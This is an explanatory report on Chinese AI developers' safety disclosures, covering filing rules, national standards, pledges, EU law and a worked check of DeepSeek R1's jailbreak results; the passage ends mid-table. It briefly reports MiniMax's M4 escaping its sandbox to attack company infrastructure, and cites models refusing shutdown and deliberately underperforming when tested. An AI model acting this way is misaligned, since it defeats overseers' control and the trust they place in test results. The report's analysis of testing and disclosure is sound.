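# What Chinese AI Developers Publish About the Safety of Their Models

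## The companies, the documents and the kinds of safety test

Chinese companies build many of the world's most widely used artificial intelligence models and offer a large share of them free. Anyone with enough computing power can download a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, run it privately and modify it. Most of these are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. These abilities can also do harm. A thief can use the same model as a security team to find flaws in software, and a model trained on chemistry may explain how to make a poison. Developers can test for such dangers before or after they release a model, but outsiders see only the results that some of them publish.

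SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has made the largest count of published safety tests, covering 857 model releases by nine developers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* names the nine: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

### The nine developers

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are big internet companies that build AI alongside shopping, video, games and search. The other five are younger and do little besides AI. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper also says that small developers put their limited computing power into a single flagship model, whereas Alibaba can maintain a family of models in many sizes.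 Its Qwen3 series of 2025 had eight language models, the largest almost 400 times the size of the smallest. A "release" may therefore be a company's main product of the year or a minor member of a big family.

In 2025 these companies usually published their models' weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights has the model itself. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes nearly every notable Chinese model of that year as open source, and reports that engineers and executives credited DeepSeek's example for this. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of proprietary models, released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June.

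By the end of 2026, releasing weights at launch had become less common. Five of the nine companies launched a new flagship model between 23 October and 3 December, and none released the weights on launch day. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its paid interface and posted the weights twelve days later, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised weights and system cards "in the coming days". TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 20 November.

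Alibaba went further and did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models in the series, including Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Global Times mentioned in early December in *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*.

Z.ai and MiniMax are each holding back a model's weights until safety work is done. Z.ai offers GLM-5.4 in its subscription plan and says it will publish the weights once it has finished hardening the model, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* found no date for the release. MiniMax hopes to publish M4's weights within a few weeks, after internal and third-party safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

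DeepSeek has been less active this autumn. The newest model on its release list (DeepSeek, 2026) is V4.1-Flash-1017, a revision of a September model, and its larger V4-Pro dates from August. The table gives each company's position between 23 November and 4 December 2026.

| Developer | Model family | Publishes weights? | Newest main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Mostly | Qwen4-Max, 16 November (closed) |
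| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Some models | Not confirmed |
| Tencent | Hy (Hunyuan) | Some models | Hy4, 4 November (open since 20 November) |
| Baidu | Ernie | Some models, since 2025 | Not confirmed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | Mostly | V4-Pro, 13 August; V4.1-Flash-1017, 17 October |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Mostly | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October (open since 4 November) |
| Z.ai | GLM | Mostly | GLM-5.4, 23 November (weights promised, no date) |
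| MiniMax | M series | Mostly | M4, 3 December (weights promised within weeks) |
| StepFun | Step | Some models | Not confirmed |

Z.ai's entry may soon be out of date. 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, reported that the company's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December, and that it would be about four times as large as the company's existing base model.

### What open weights change

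If a company finds a fault in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can fix the fault quickly or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot correct or withdraw their copies.

Many safeguards aren't included when a user downloads a model's weights. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Z.ai's previous flagship, describes two that Z.ai runs on its own platform, a classifier that screens users' requests and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning as it works. Xataka reports that Revolut, a British financial company, set 2,000 engineers to program with GLM-5.3 on Revolut's own servers. Z.ai's checks don't run there, so Revolut would have to build its own. The downloaded weights do retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but a user with some technical skill can undo it with further training. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted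 to Lead on AI Safety?* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, as calling open models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse".

Safeguards of this type probably matter more than Interconnects concludes. It argues that they barely matter when open weights are on their way, whether from Z.ai or another developer. But Z.ai let selected security partners try GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, which gives defenders at least a little time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cyber-security data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and teaching a model something it never learned should take more work than removing a refusal. A developer has to take these steps before publishing the weights. After that, a bad test result can still warn users and shape the next model,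 but it can't stop people from obtaining the one already released.

Many people build on these models. Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, 63% of new modified models in September 2025 were based on Chinese models, according to figures collected by Meinhardt and colleagues. A modified model can inherit weaknesses from the original, and a programmer who adapts a model without testing it can judge its safety only from the developer's documents.

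### Where a safety result can appear

Such a programmer usually first sees the model card, a short text on the model's download page. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), as a brief statement of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A full system card of 2026 is a far longer account of risks, tests and safeguards. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, the US company Anthropic discusses how much Mythos 5 could help an attacker if the model's safeguards were off, and whether it crosses the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

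Chinese developers put most of their documentation effort into the technical report, which describes how they built a model and how it scores. These reports can cover mathematics and programming in great detail, but a section on safety is optional. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four model families from 2025 and noted a dedicated section on safety evaluations in the report for one, Moonshot's Kimi K2. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, they mention only detailed scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

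They also recorded when each report came out. DeepSeek published its report on R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, two days after launch. Z.ai took a week and a half for GLM-4.5, Alibaba two weeks for Qwen3, and Moonshot two and a half weeks for Kimi K2. Someone who checks on launch day may therefore find no report, even if one appears within weeks. Fast release schedules may be part of the reason. Interconnects guesses that Z.ai takes days to release a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. A company that releases a model within days has little time to write up safety tests before launch.

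The launch post appears on the day the model is released. It is a blog entry or announcement that presents the model to customers and the press, largely to sell it. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces "our most capable 3T-class open-weight model", where 3T means about three trillion parameters. Launch posts can still include safety results, so they are worth reading to the end.

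The least obvious place to find safety information is the supplement to a journal article, a file of extra material published online with the paper. DeepSeek published a second, peer-reviewed paper on R1 months after the model's launch, with a 12-page safety report in the supplement. The launch post and the original technical report came out before the safety report existed, so readers could not have found it through either.

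### What the tests measure

SemiAnalysis counted several kinds of result, including those on harmful output, jailbreak resistance, privacy and dangerous capabilities. In a content-safety test, the simplest kind, a tester directly asks the model for something harmful or illegal, such as a letter that threatens a witness, and records whether the model complies. Chinese content-safety tests also cover political content that the authorities prohibit, so a high score may reflect censorship as well as protection from harm.

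Many models that refuse a direct request comply when the same request is disguised, for example when a tester asks for the threatening letter as a page from a crime novel. Such a disguise is called a jailbreak. Tests of jailbreak resistance usually measure the share of attempts that succeed, but they can also measure the effort required. Lingua Sinica cites tests by the UK institute in which some models resisted jailbreaks for up to seven hours.

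Privacy tests check whether a model reveals personal information it should withhold. For example, a tester could name a private individual whose address appeared in the training text and see whether the model gives the address.

All of these measure how a model responds to a request. A dangerous-capability test measures what the model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer system, and the tester may switch off its refusals. Moonshot published a result of this kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre reports that the public version solved 81% of a set of cyber-security problems called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions on cyber-security training. The restrictions reduced the model's success on these problems by only about a tenth, and anyone who downloads the weights can use the capability that remains.

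A capability finding can also be an account of what a model did, rather than a score. MiniMax reported that during development, M4 combined several software flaws to escape its sandbox (a sealed environment for running a model the developer does not yet trust) and attacked the company's infrastructure. Mediasat adds that MiniMax then reduced some of the public model's cyber-security abilities.

Capability tests matter most for models with open weights. A refusal rate describes the model as the developer released it and no longer applies once somebody retrains the model to comply, but the retrained model keeps its ability to write an attack.

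### Testing a model and publishing the result

A developer can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing. It may keep the results for its engineers, show them to a customer under contract, or submit them to Chinese regulators in a filing that the public never sees in full. A lack of published results therefore doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. SemiAnalysis included this caution with its own count. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis researchers reviewed model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and that "no result" applies only to those materials.

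The opposite mistake is to treat a company's description of its safety work as a result. Arab48 gives the example of DeepSeek, which says in a general document about its training methods that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had added safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* relays a report that it had also filtered material on offensive hacking out of the training data. Both companies may be describing their work accurately, but these statements don't show how often a particular model still gives harmful answers, so readers can't compare it with the next version or with a competitor's model. SemiAnalysis excluded claims like these from its count, which required a specific result for a named model.

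A company that publishes safety results does not necessarily have a safer model. Lingua Sinica found that DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Publishing that figure makes DeepSeek look worse than a developer that published none, but DeepSeek's users at least know that they need their own protections.

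## What laws and pledges require the companies to publish

China's AI rules did not require DeepSeek to publish that jailbreak rate. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it and give regulators a detailed account of how it works. It must publish much less, mainly a filing number, a general description of the algorithm and some information about what the service is for. Some companies have also signed voluntary pledges to be open about risks. The EU's rules apply to Chinese companies that offer models there, but most of the safety evidence they require also goes to officials rather than the public.

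### Filing a public AI service

Chinese filing rules apply to online services that can influence public opinion, such as forums, blogs and chatbots. Jernite, Chen and colleagues, in *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by researchers at Hugging Face and elsewhere, describe what a company has to do when its service runs on a large language model. The work falls into five steps:

1. The company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, under a category such as "generation and synthesis".
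2. It submits technical details of the model, including its size, its architecture and the logic by which it retrieves and generates text.
3. It documents the training data: where the data came from, whether the company may lawfully use it, how the company filtered out illegal or harmful material, and how much is domestic or foreign.
4. It carries out a security self-assessment. Testers put sensitive prompts to the model and check that the answers fit "Socialist Core Values" and don't threaten national security or social stability.
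5. It displays its filing number on the service, links to the public filing record and discloses the basic principles of the algorithm.

Only the fifth step produces anything the public can read. Anyone can find DeepSeek or Baidu's Ernie Bot in the CAC's registry and reasonably infer that the company assessed the service, but only the company and the regulator see how the model scored.

Companies take the procedure seriously. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Several major products came out once the rules took effect that August.

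The filing requirement fits open-weight models less well. It applies to services that people in China can use, and posting model weights on Hugging Face doesn't obviously count as offering one. Most big developers also run a chatbot or a paid interface, so they have likely filed something. But regulators may learn little about the smallest Qwen model from a filing for Alibaba's chatbot, and a programmer abroad can download and run that model without using any Alibaba service.

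### Public descriptions of algorithms

DeepSeek's page on model mechanisms and training is an example of the public description that companies post. DeepSeek claims there, in general terms, that it tests its models for safety, but it gives no results for any model.

The filing rules don't require companies to publish test results. A company can disclose the "basic principles" of a language model by explaining that it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents and is then trained further to follow instructions. That description fits nearly every model the company has made, so it can use the same page for many releases, whereas a test result applies to one version and is out of date when the next appears.

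These pages do have a use. They tell people roughly what data a company trains on and what kinds of mistake to expect.

### What the national standard tests

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what to test in the step-four self-assessment and which scores count as a pass. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by a research center at Georgetown University, lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax among the organizations that drafted it. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not binding in itself. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, so a company that wants to get through the filing procedure has good reason to meet it.

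The standard covers 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by gender, age or region. Five are commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy. The last two, badly inaccurate answers and useless ones, matter for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

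Testers draw their questions from three banks, which the company builds in advance and updates at least once a month.

| What the questions test | Size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
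| Whether the model answers what it should answer | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model can therefore give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and pass. This is stricter than it sounds, because the question bank should consist of prompts likely to draw out unsafe answers, and ordinary users will mostly ask about other things. But an outsider learns little from a pass. A model that fails on 1% of the questions and one that fails on 9% both meet the standard, and a business choosing between them would want to know which had the lower rate.

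The third bank tests whether the model refuses too many questions. A model could pass the other two by refusing every question about politics, so the company must also ask it about subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model must answer nearly all of these questions, which in practice means discussing politics in a form the authorities accept.

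Even published scores would be hard to compare. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk, but companies write their own questions. One company could write much harder questions than another and score worse with a safer model. Jernite and colleagues describe the filing assessment as using a standardized set of prompts, which would reduce this problem for the regulator but not for the public.

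The 90% mark applies to the model's unfiltered output. The score in the company's records would therefore be especially useful to people who download the weights, since they run the model without the company's filters.

The model assessment largely omits dangerous capabilities. A company could include a request for malicious software in its question bank, under legally prohibited content, and record whether the model complied. But the assessment doesn't test whether the software would work, whether a model could break into a network unaided, or what it would do after someone had trained away its refusals. There is also no pass mark for jailbreak resistance, although companies must monitor users' inputs for adversarial attacks. *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, similarly found that China's first national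 AI security standards focused on current harms rather than emerging risks from the most capable models.

The standard also sets limits on training data. A company may not train on a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy" content. Before training, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be free of such content.

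Under the standard, a company should repeat its safety assessment after every "important" update to a released model and keep a record, which an assessor can ask to see. The standard doesn't define "important", so it is unclear whether a revision such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 would qualify. Still, a company that follows the standard should have a dated result on file for each of its major models. If it publishes none, it most likely has results that it hasn't released.

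A separate section on transparency lists what the company must make public. The homepage must state which people, situations and uses the service suits. Users must also be able to find the service's limitations, a summary of its models and algorithms, and the personal data it collects. If the company offers a programming interface, it must put the same information in the documentation. The list doesn't include test results, and the closest item is the service's limitations, which a company can cover with a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes.

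CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies comply, because the standard lets them keep the necessary records private.

### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

Dangerous capabilities do appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a version every year since 2024. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* dates the second version to 15 September 2025, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, dates the third to 14 September 2026. Each version lists AI risks and suggests countermeasures.

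Version 2.0 discusses the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that developers keep sensitive material in these fields out of the training data and build emergency "circuit breakers" for systems that escape human control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes into more detail on what models have already done, citing reports of models that refused to shut down and of others that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. If models change their behavior when tested, a safety score alone is less informative, and a developer who publishes one should explain how the testers ruled this out.

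Neither framework obliges developers to do anything, so neither creates duties tied to a model's capability. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call version 2.0 "not a binding regulatory document". China's foreign ministry described version 3.0 as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

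Capability plays some part in Chinese policy. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme that grades risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors and adds that countermeasures should match the grade. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean opinion piece, reports that there are five grades. A very capable model with few users and a harmless purpose might still get a low grade under this scheme, whereas under the safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, a single dangerous ability can be enough to trigger new safeguards.

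The grades could also acquire legal weight. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the US would, and version 1.0 offers a precedent. Within four months of publishing it, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labeling AI-generated content, are already in effect. Regulators may not need to wait for binding standards. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said officials can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He also thought that companies that follow it would earn more trust from customers, though customers would need some way to tell which companies do.

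China has come closest to imposing a duty based on capability with agents, the AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Standard reports that a May 2026 policy from the CAC and two other bodies requires agent developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. Officials are also drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The reported requirements cover control of the agent and information for its users, but do not include publishing test results.

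When officials launched version 3.0, they described a system of checks that also doesn't include publication. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, spoke of companies assessing themselves, third parties verifying the results and regulators making spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the website of China National Radio. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC data and technology center, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails. If the regulator's own specialists think current testing falls short, a completed filing can't be very strong evidence that a model's guardrails work.

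### Reporting incidents

Something can still go wrong after a model passes its developer's tests. China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which also took effect on 1 November 2025, require network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Outsiders learned of M4's escape from its sandbox because MiniMax chose to describe it. Another company could have kept such an incident from the public and reported it to officials only if it was serious enough to require that.

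Other recent changes have not altered what developers must publish. TC260 issued guidelines in September 2025 on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, and China has added a passage on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #23* that the revised law creates no new binding obligations for developers, and that China prefers adding AI provisions to existing laws over passing a separate AI law. Experts have nevertheless drafted versions of a separate law, which *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026.

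### What the companies have promised

The companies' own pledges go further than the law on openness, at least in their wording. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry that also tests models, announced them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes three main promises. The companies would attack their own models to find severe threats, a practice called red-teaming. They would be transparent with both the public and governments about what their most advanced models can and can't do. And they would set up internal structures to keep these models secure. The commitments also include a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

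DeepSeek signed, and so did Zhipu, the company now called Z.ai. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* confirms the total of 17.

Singer doesn't mention any deadline, reporting duty or outside check in the pledge, or any public account of whether the companies kept it. DeepSeek's behavior suggests that the promise of transparency was loose. It launched R1 about a month after signing, and the model's safety report followed only months later. One could argue that DeepSeek kept its promise in the end, or that a safety report loses much of its purpose if it arrives after millions of people have started using the model. Singer's description of the pledge doesn't settle which reading is right.

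The industry alliance behind the commitments also produced a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that, according to Singer, laid the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the commitments follow the same path, the transparency they promise about frontier models could become a legal requirement.

Singer thinks the Chinese text borrowed from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul text is stricter about extreme risks. Its signatories agreed to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what they would do if a model reached them, and to publish this in a safety framework. The organizers approached several Chinese companies, but Zhipu was the only one to sign at the summit.

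Other signatories from outside the US kept this promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI systems, covers twelve published policies, including those of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Z.ai had apparently not published one by late 2025. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, another US nonprofit, marks three companies "No safety framework publicly found". These were very probably Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the three Chinese developers in the institute's survey, since the American ones had all published some form of framework by then.

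Z.ai promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Z.ai's missing framework is therefore the clearest case of a Chinese developer falling short of a specific public commitment. Even without test results, a framework would have let readers compare what Z.ai said it would do with what it did for GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with three trillion parameters, may well exceed that threshold, though the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how many calculations its training took.

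Developers of systemic-risk models must run safety evaluations, including adversarial tests, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The Act mainly requires other developers to produce documents, and Article 53 specifies who can see each one.

| Document | Who sees it | Must open-source models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Only if they pose systemic risk |
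| Information on capabilities and limits | Companies that build products on the model | Only if they pose systemic risk |
| Copyright policy | No duty to publish | Yes |
| Summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

The evaluation results are in the first document, which the public has no right to see. The developer has to publish only the document about training data. European law therefore has much the same gap as Chinese law, although it requires more evidence about the most powerful models.

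Alibaba must prepare full technical documentation for Qwen4-Max if it offers that model in the EU, because it has not released the weights. The exemption for open-source models lets Alibaba release a smaller Qwen model under an open-source license without that documentation, although it will have no control over what people do with the weights.

Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories fill in a standard form covering a model's license, technical specifications, uses and datasets, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code's safety and security chapter, which applies to systemic-risk models, comes closer to requiring a public safety disclosure. METR (2025) drew mainly on that chapter to write a sample safety framework for companies, in which the developer publishes summaries of its framework and of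 its reports on individual models "as necessary". A reluctant company could use that phrase to justify publishing little, and a summary could leave out the scores.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it does not yet have to publish even the summary of R1's training data.

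## How to judge one release's safety disclosure: DeepSeek's models as worked cases

The safety report that DeepSeek put in a journal supplement months after R1's launch is a good case for learning how to check a disclosure, because R1 looks either very safe or very unsafe in it depending on how somebody runs the model. The check has six steps:

1. Note the model's exact name and the date people could first use it.
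2. Collect the model card, code repository, technical report, launch post, any journal article with its supplement, and the company's Chinese-language pages.
3. Search them for a specific safety result that names the model.
4. Compare the date of the result with the date of the launch.
5. Record what the testers measured, who they were, which version they used, and whether external filters were on.
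6. Work out whether another party could repeat the test.

If the search turns up nothing, the right entry is "no result found", with the search date and a list of the documents checked, because "not tested" would be a guess.

### Which model is "R1"?

DeepSeek launched R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3-Base, which it also used for V3, its general-purpose model from December 2024.

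Several other models share the R1 name. On the same day as R1, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, an earlier experiment in training a model to reason, and six smaller "distilled" models. These are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server full of expensive chips, so someone who runs "DeepSeek R1" on a laptop almost certainly has a distilled model. In May 2025 DeepSeek also released a revised R1, called R1-0528.

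The safety report DeepSeek later published covers R1 and V3 but has no results for R1-Zero or the distilled models. Users of those models can't safely assume that R1's results apply to them. A distilled model's safety depends partly on the Qwen or Llama model it was built from, which DeepSeek's tests of R1 didn't cover.

People often wrongly assume that one model's safety result applies to a sister model. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%, although both were developed from the same base model. Using V3's figure to estimate R1's would have understated R1's rate by more than half. An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.

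A sister model's documents are still worth searching. V3's safety results, for example, are in R1's supplement, not in V3's own report. A result can come from any document, as long as the testers ran the model being judged.

### Where to look, and for which words

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which assesses how transparent AI developers are, collected a useful set of DeepSeek documents for its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Besides the technical report and the journal supplement, it used DeepSeek's code repositories, R1's Hugging Face page, the privacy policy, the terms of use and the company's general page on its algorithms. The policies will mostly contain general claims, but they are quick to read.

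Searching these documents only for "safety" can miss relevant passages, because Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security, and English texts by Chinese developers often mix the two. In DeepSeek's safety report, for example, R1's "security performance" refers to how often the model gives harmful answers. Other useful search terms are "harmless", "refusal", "jailbreak" and "red team", and on Chinese pages 安全评估 (safety assessment) and 越狱 (jailbreak).

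### What DeepSeek published at launch

In its original technical report on R1, published in January 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the last stage of training aimed to make the model more helpful and more harmless. It also wrote that during this stage it had checked R1's whole response, including the written reasoning, for harmful or biased content. Both are general safety claims, and DeepSeek gave no results for either.

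One number in the launch report came closer to being a safety result. R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions in Chinese, while V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to R1's safety training, which had taught the model to refuse some of the questions, and said that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70%. The report is still better classed as having no safety result, because the figure measures how many useful answers R1 lost through that training, and R1 could have lost them and still told people how to make explosives. A generous reader could count the figure as a safety finding, since it names the model and measures an effect of its safety training.

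Counting a general claim as a result is probably the easiest of the errors to make, because such claims can be specific and sincere. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the sentence would change if the tests had gone differently. "We checked the model for harmful content" would read the same whether R1 had failed 2% of the checks or 40%.

### Eight months later

The results appeared with R1's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI team, 2025), whose supplement contains the safety report. *Nature* published the paper on 17 September 2025, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. That was just under eight months after R1's launch and almost nine after V3's.

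According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added clarifications about R1's safety in response to comments from the journal's reviewers. One of them, Hugging Face engineer Lewis Tunstall, said that without a norm of sharing this sort of information, it is very hard to judge whether a model poses risks. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. Most releases never go through a journal, so peer review is unlikely to become the usual route to disclosure.

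By September many people had switched to newer models. DeepSeek's own chatbot was running V3.1, and people who wanted to download R1 could choose the updated R1-0528. The results were most useful to people still running the January weights, but those users hadn't had the results for most of the time the model was in use.

DeepSeek also put the safety report into an expanded version of its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues. The expanded version has the same title and web address as the January original, and a search engine may still show the January date. Someone who opens it today could easily conclude, wrongly, that DeepSeek published a full set of jailbreak results in launch week.

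This can't be right, because DeepSeek copied some of the benchmark scores in the text from a public website in April 2025, and the text compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. When a paper has several versions, the earliest one in its version history is the launch document. If no history is available, the release date of the newest model in the comparison tables is the earliest the developer could have written them.

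### The filter around the model

Many of R1's scores come in pairs, so a reader needs to know what DeepSeek tested before looking at them. One score is for R1 alone, and the other is for R1 with what DeepSeek calls its "risk control system", a filter that runs in its official services.

The filter works in two stages. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to V3, with instructions to check the answer against eleven standards. These cover areas including illegal activity, discrimination, self-harm, invented personal data, risky financial advice and compliance with "local policies". Depending on the result, the system may retract the exchange.

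None of this comes with the weights. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service build something similar. It published the full instructions to V3 so that others can copy them, but it only described the keyword list.

The scores for R1 alone therefore apply to people who download the model, and the filtered scores apply to people who use DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek says the results for other companies' models reflect both the model's own safety and any filters its maker applies. Comparing R1 alone with Claude or GPT-4o is thus somewhat unfair to R1, but it shows how much safety a business would give up if it switched from one of those services to a copy of R1 without filters.

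### What DeepSeek tested

DeepSeek used six public benchmarks. Simple Safety Tests consists of blunt requests about subjects such as scams, child abuse and suicide. BBQ tests for bias based on age, religion, race and other traits. Anthropic Red Team reuses prompts from people who tried to make Anthropic's model misbehave. XSTest includes legitimate questions that an over-cautious model would refuse. Do-Not-Answer covers 61 kinds of risk, and HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text as well as more dangerous requests.

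DeepSeek took the scores for the first four from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford, and ran the last two itself. HarmBench's official method uses a fairly small model to judge the answers, which DeepSeek found unreliable, so it used GPT-4o instead. That may well be an improvement, but it means these scores aren't comparable with HarmBench scores from other papers.

The company also wrote its own test. It divided unsafe content into 28 types, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each, and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in all. GPT-4o classified the answers as unsafe, safe, or rejected. A safe answer engages with the question and warns the user about the risks, while a rejection declines to answer. DeepSeek compared a sample of these judgments with human ones and found that more than 95% agreed.

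For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and randomly combined them with questions from its own test. It also translated the questions into 50 languages, producing a set of 9,330 questions. The table gives the main results in percent.

| Result | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
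| Average of six benchmarks (higher is safer) | 85.9 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
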